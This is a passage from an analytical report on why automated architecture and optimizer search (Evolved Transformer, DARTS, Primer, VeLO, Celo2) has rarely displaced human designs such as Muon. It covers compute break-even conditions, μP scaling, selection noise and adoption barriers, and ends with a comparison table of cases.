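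Whether the search for the Evolved Transformer saved compute overall depends on $s$. The search took less than 3 percent of the compute that Google later used to train Meena, a chatbot built on the searched design. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* calculates that using the design for Meena saved about 15 times the emissions of the search. It also corrects an earlier estimate of the search's emissions, which was 88 times too high for Google's data centers because it assumed that the search had trained full-size models. But when So and colleagues trained the Evolved Transformer at 110 million parameters in a different codebase, it needed slightly more compute than the plain Transformer to reach the same quality. It learned more per step, but its extra layers made each step slower. In that setting $s$ is negative, so the design cannot save enough compute to offset even a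 small search.

The break-even condition also leaves out the compute needed to find $s$. Training the standard Transformer that So and colleagues used for comparison took 14 times as much compute as their search.

### Why cheap search did not take over

Several methods need little compute, yet none has displaced human designs, which suggests that the compute needed for search is not the main obstacle. DARTS took a few GPU-days. *Celo* (2025) reports meta-training in 24 GPU-hours, and Celo2 needed 4.5. For translation models, *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes DARTSformer, a DARTS-style search that cost about $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer search. The DARTSformer design did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

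When $S$ is close to zero, a search needs only a positive $s$ at the size where people use the design. Methods with $S$ this low mostly failed to achieve this. DARTS barely beat random search, and Celo2 had no advantage over Muon at 1.3 billion parameters.

A narrower version of the cost explanation survives. If a search trains $K$ candidates at full size, then $S=Kc$, and the condition becomes

$$K < sN .$$

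The cost of a run cancels out, so it does not affect the limit on the number of trials, $K$. A laboratory that plans three runs at its largest size and hopes to save 30 percent on each can afford $K<0.9$, less than one trial. Cheaper computation does not help if the laboratory responds by training larger models. The limit is much looser for phone networks, because a faster design running on millions of phones can save enough to cover the cost of thousands of trials.

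### Judging candidates at the size of use

The cases divide fairly well by the size at which researchers tested the candidates. For MobileNetV4, Liquid AI's models, Puzzle and AlphaEvolve's kernels, they tested candidates at or near the final size, and all of these searches led to released models or to code that Google uses. The Evolved Transformer, AutoAugment and VeLO were developed on much smaller tasks, and each lost some or all of its advantage on larger models.

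Some cases do not fit the explanation that designs found at small scale fail to carry over to larger scale. NASNet found its cells on tiny images, and they still worked on ImageNet. Primer's gain persisted in models of up to 1.9 billion parameters. DARTS, by contrast, found little even though it made only a modest jump, from 8 cells during the search to 20 in the final network. Most of the successful searches also optimized speed or memory, which engineers can measure precisely, and this may explain their success as much as the size of the candidates does.

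The small versions of MnasNet come closer to separating the two causes, because the method and the reward stayed the same. Searching at the small size beat shrinking a larger model found by search by only 0.8 to 1.9 points. Candidate size therefore matters, but less than the contrast between phone networks and VeLO suggests.

### How much μP repairs

Some failures to transfer come from the settings rather than the design. The scaling rule μP, which helped both learned optimizers and Muon, corrects for this by keeping the effect of each training step on a layer's outputs independent of width.

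Take a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs of typical size 1 and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs. As with a learned optimizer, Adam's changes to the weights add up, so their effect on an output grows in proportion to $d_{\text{in}}$. Muon's update has singular values of about 1, so it roughly preserves the length of an input it lines up with. That length is $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, and spreading it over the outputs gives each a change of about $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}$. The learning rates must cancel these factors:

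$$\eta_{\text{Adam}}\propto\frac{1}{d_{\text{in}}},\qquad \eta_{\text{Muon}}\propto\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}} .$$

If a square layer grows from 512 to 4,096 units, Adam's learning rate should fall to an eighth while Muon's stays the same.

Using the wrong scaling rule can make a good optimizer look as if it fails at scale. Qiu and colleagues scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay in inverse proportion to width, which works well for AdamW. At 1.4 billion parameters, Muon's speed-up over AdamW fell below 1.1×, compared with about 1.4× under the correct rule. Thérien and colleagues saw a similar effect with learned optimizers. Without μP, one learned optimizer diverged on networks more than 2,048 units wide. The version with μP, which took 100 GPU-hours to meta-train, still worked at a width of 8,192.

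But μP's theory assumes that width grows indefinitely while the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed, unlike in real training runs. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on widths from 128 to 4,096, the best learning rate still drifted for several optimizers. For SOAP, the size of the updates depended on width from the start. Two additions largely fixed this: splitting matrices into blocks of constant size, or rescaling each update so that its largest singular value has exactly the intended size. The rule that weight decay should shrink with width comes from experiments, not from μP. Qiu and colleagues also warn that the learning rate may need a further correction when width changes by more than a factor of ten.

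μP solves only part of the problem for automated search. It keeps one design's settings suitable as the network widens, but it does not predict which of two well-tuned designs will perform better at a larger size, and their loss curves can cross. Qiu and colleagues worked out the scaling for each optimizer by hand, in a few lines of algebra. A search over thousands of update rules would have to automate that step. Rescaling every update by its largest singular value might do so, since it needs no separate derivation for each rule.

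### The best of 1,000 equal candidates

Benchmark overfitting does not require any flaw in the search. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and each score contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One score has a 99.931 percent chance of being less than $3.2\sigma$ above the true value. The chance that all 1,000 stay below that line is

$$0.99931^{1000}\approx0.50 ,$$

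so the winner is as likely as not to look more than 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. For the average, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that applies to any number of candidates $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\approx\big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n)+0.942\big)^4\,\sigma ,$$

which is $3.24\sigma$ for $n=1{,}000$. Much of the illusion appears early. A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $1.54\sigma$ for only ten candidates, while the formula gives just $3.86\sigma$ for 10,000.

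In the DARTS search space, Yang and colleagues found that retraining an architecture with a new seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. If the noise is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.115 points. The best of 1,000 identical networks would then seem about 0.37 points better than it really is. DARTS's published result was only 0.21 points above the average random architecture.

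Real candidates do differ, so part of a winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal and plant breeding. If true quality varies among candidates with standard deviation $\tau$, then on average

$$\text{true lead}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{measured lead},$$

where both leads are over the average candidate. The 214 random architectures that Yang and colleagues trained had a total standard deviation of 0.23, so about three quarters of the variance was real. The best one reached 97.56 percent, a measured lead of 0.53 points, of which about 0.40 should survive retraining. That leaves 97.43 percent, still better than DARTS's 97.24, though training all 214 networks took far more compute.

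Training every candidate with four different seeds halves this noise but takes four times the compute. Retraining only the winner with new seeds takes much less compute. This removes the average bias if researchers report only the new runs, since those runs played no part in choosing the winner, but it does not help researchers choose a better one.

Researchers cannot tell from new seeds whether a design suits only one dataset, so they also need to test it on tasks that the search never used. In Yang and colleagues' study, the CNAS method had the largest gain over random architectures on CIFAR-10 but did worse than them on each of the other four datasets.

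Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores better. With 16 reused test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. Checking the result on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final results.

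Overfitting and noise can therefore explain many of the small gains that papers reported on CIFAR-10, but they explain less about large models. NASNet, Primer and AutoAugment's ImageNet policy all helped on data that their searches had not used. VeLO's trouble with large models and long runs was too consistent to be due to chance.

### Search spaces with little left to find

A rival explanation is that people had already made the most important design choices when they defined the search space. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the DARTS operations with a deliberately poor set, including plain convolutions up to 11 pixels wide. The average accuracy of random architectures fell by only 0.18 points, so even the choice of operations mattered little once people had fixed the layout of the cells. Researchers could easily miss this, because many papers left out the random baselines that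 *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* recommends.

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* stated in 2023 that search had already overtaken the best human designs on many tasks. It also noted that researchers modeled most of the popular search spaces on the best human designs of the time. According to the survey, a small space full of human choices makes good architectures easy to find, while a large space of basic operations could contain something new but takes longer to search.

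Puzzle and AutoML-Zero count against this explanation as a general rule. Random choice did badly in their search spaces, so there was plenty for a search to find. Primer is another counterexample. The Evolved Transformer's search space could not express any of Primer's modifications except changes in size, and Google's later search, which produced Primer, did better after people had widened the space. But both searches had to start from copies of the Transformer, and Lion's had to start from AdamW. People therefore supplied much of the answer through either the search space or the starting point.

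This explanation predicts quite well which searches beat random choice. It doesn't explain why people rather than programs have found the better search spaces, as Muon's designers did when they began treating each weight matrix as a whole.

### Kernels, libraries and failed runs

A good searched design might also go unused. VeLO's slow code and dependence on JAX put off users regardless of the quality of its updates. Software also changes the size of a gain. On the same small task and the same type of chip, Primer was 2.1 times as fast as the Transformer in one Google library and 1.7 times as fast in another. Savings should also differ across hardware, according to So and colleagues.

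Laboratories also have reason to distrust published gains. Wen and colleagues list nine optimizers whose inventors claimed to at least double AdamW's speed, but in their own tests no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. They argue that weak baselines have undermined confidence in new methods and slowed adoption.

The risk of a failed run makes small gains even less attractive. Suppose a new design saves a share $s$ of a run, but with probability $q$ the run fails completely and the laboratory has to repeat it with the old design. Measured in runs of the old design, the expected cost is $1-s$ for the new run plus $q$ for the possible repeat. Switching is worthwhile on average only if

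$$(1-s)+q<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<s .$$

A speed-up of 1.4 times saves 29 percent, which justifies a risk of failure of up to 29 percent, while a saving of 2 percent justifies a risk of at most 2 percent. Stopping a bad run early would reduce the waste, but Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so a laboratory that compares them halfway through may stop the wrong run.

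Muon faced the same barriers. It needed custom code, a second optimizer for some weights and, in Kimi K2, a fix for exploding attention scores. It was still used in several of the largest open models within about two years. Some searched designs were easier to install. Swish takes one line of code and became widely used. Celo2 also takes one line to install in Optax, an optimizer library for JAX, and Lion uses less memory than AdamW, but neither has replaced AdamW or Muon in the leading open language models. Adoption barriers can therefore delay a good design and prevent the adoption of a marginal one, but a design with a large and reliable gain seems to be adopted despite them.

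### The cases compared

Muon appears in the table as the human-designed rival. The costs cover the search and not the tests that followed.

| Case | What was searched | Search cost | Size of search and size of use | Result in independent tests | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | Cells of an image network | 2,000 GPU-days | 32-pixel images; ImageNet photographs | Slightly higher error when Liu and colleagues retrained it | Later search spaces copy its cell layout |
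| DARTS | Cells of an image network | 4 GPU-days | 8 cells; 20 cells | About level with random search | Reference method in research |
| MnasNet and its successors | Layers of phone networks | 288 TPU-days for MnasNet | Full size, with short training | MobileNetV3 kept two thirds of its lead over MobileNetV2 when retrained | MobileNetV4 is in a benchmark for phones |
| Puzzle | Replacement parts for a trained language model | Training the parts, then seconds for the solver | The same model | None known | NVIDIA released several models |
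| Evolved Transformer | Blocks of a translation model | 1,360 TPU-days | About 60 million parameters; up to billions | Worse than the Transformer from about 220 million parameters | Absent from the leading open models |
| Primer | Programs for a language-model block | 1,146 TPU-days | 35 million parameters; 1.9 billion | Squared ReLU alone gave no significant gain at 1.2 billion | Squared ReLU in some NVIDIA models |
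| AutoAugment | Image distortions | 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 | 4,000 images and a small network; full datasets and large networks | No better than uniform random choice | An option in training libraries |
| VeLO | Weights of a learned optimizer | 4,000 TPU-months | Mostly under 25 million parameters; unreliable above about 600 million | Slower than Adam at lowering training loss | Research baseline |
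| Celo2 | Weights of a learned update rule | 4.5 GPU-hours | Tiny image classifiers; 1.3 billion parameters | None known | Research |
| Lion | Optimizer programs | 3,000 TPU-days | Tasks of up to 20 minutes; 7.5 billion parameters | About level with AdamW on language models | Google's model for predicting ad clicks |
| ASI-Arch | Linear-attention designs | 20,000 GPU-hours | 20 million parameters; tested at 340 million | None known | No known use in large models |
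| Fable 5 on the NanoGPT speedrun | Optimizer and training settings | 8.7 days on eight GPUs | 124 million parameters; untested at larger sizes | None known | Contest only |
| Muon | Designed by people | Unknown amount of human work | Small contest models; more than a trillion parameters | 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW | Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Qwen models |
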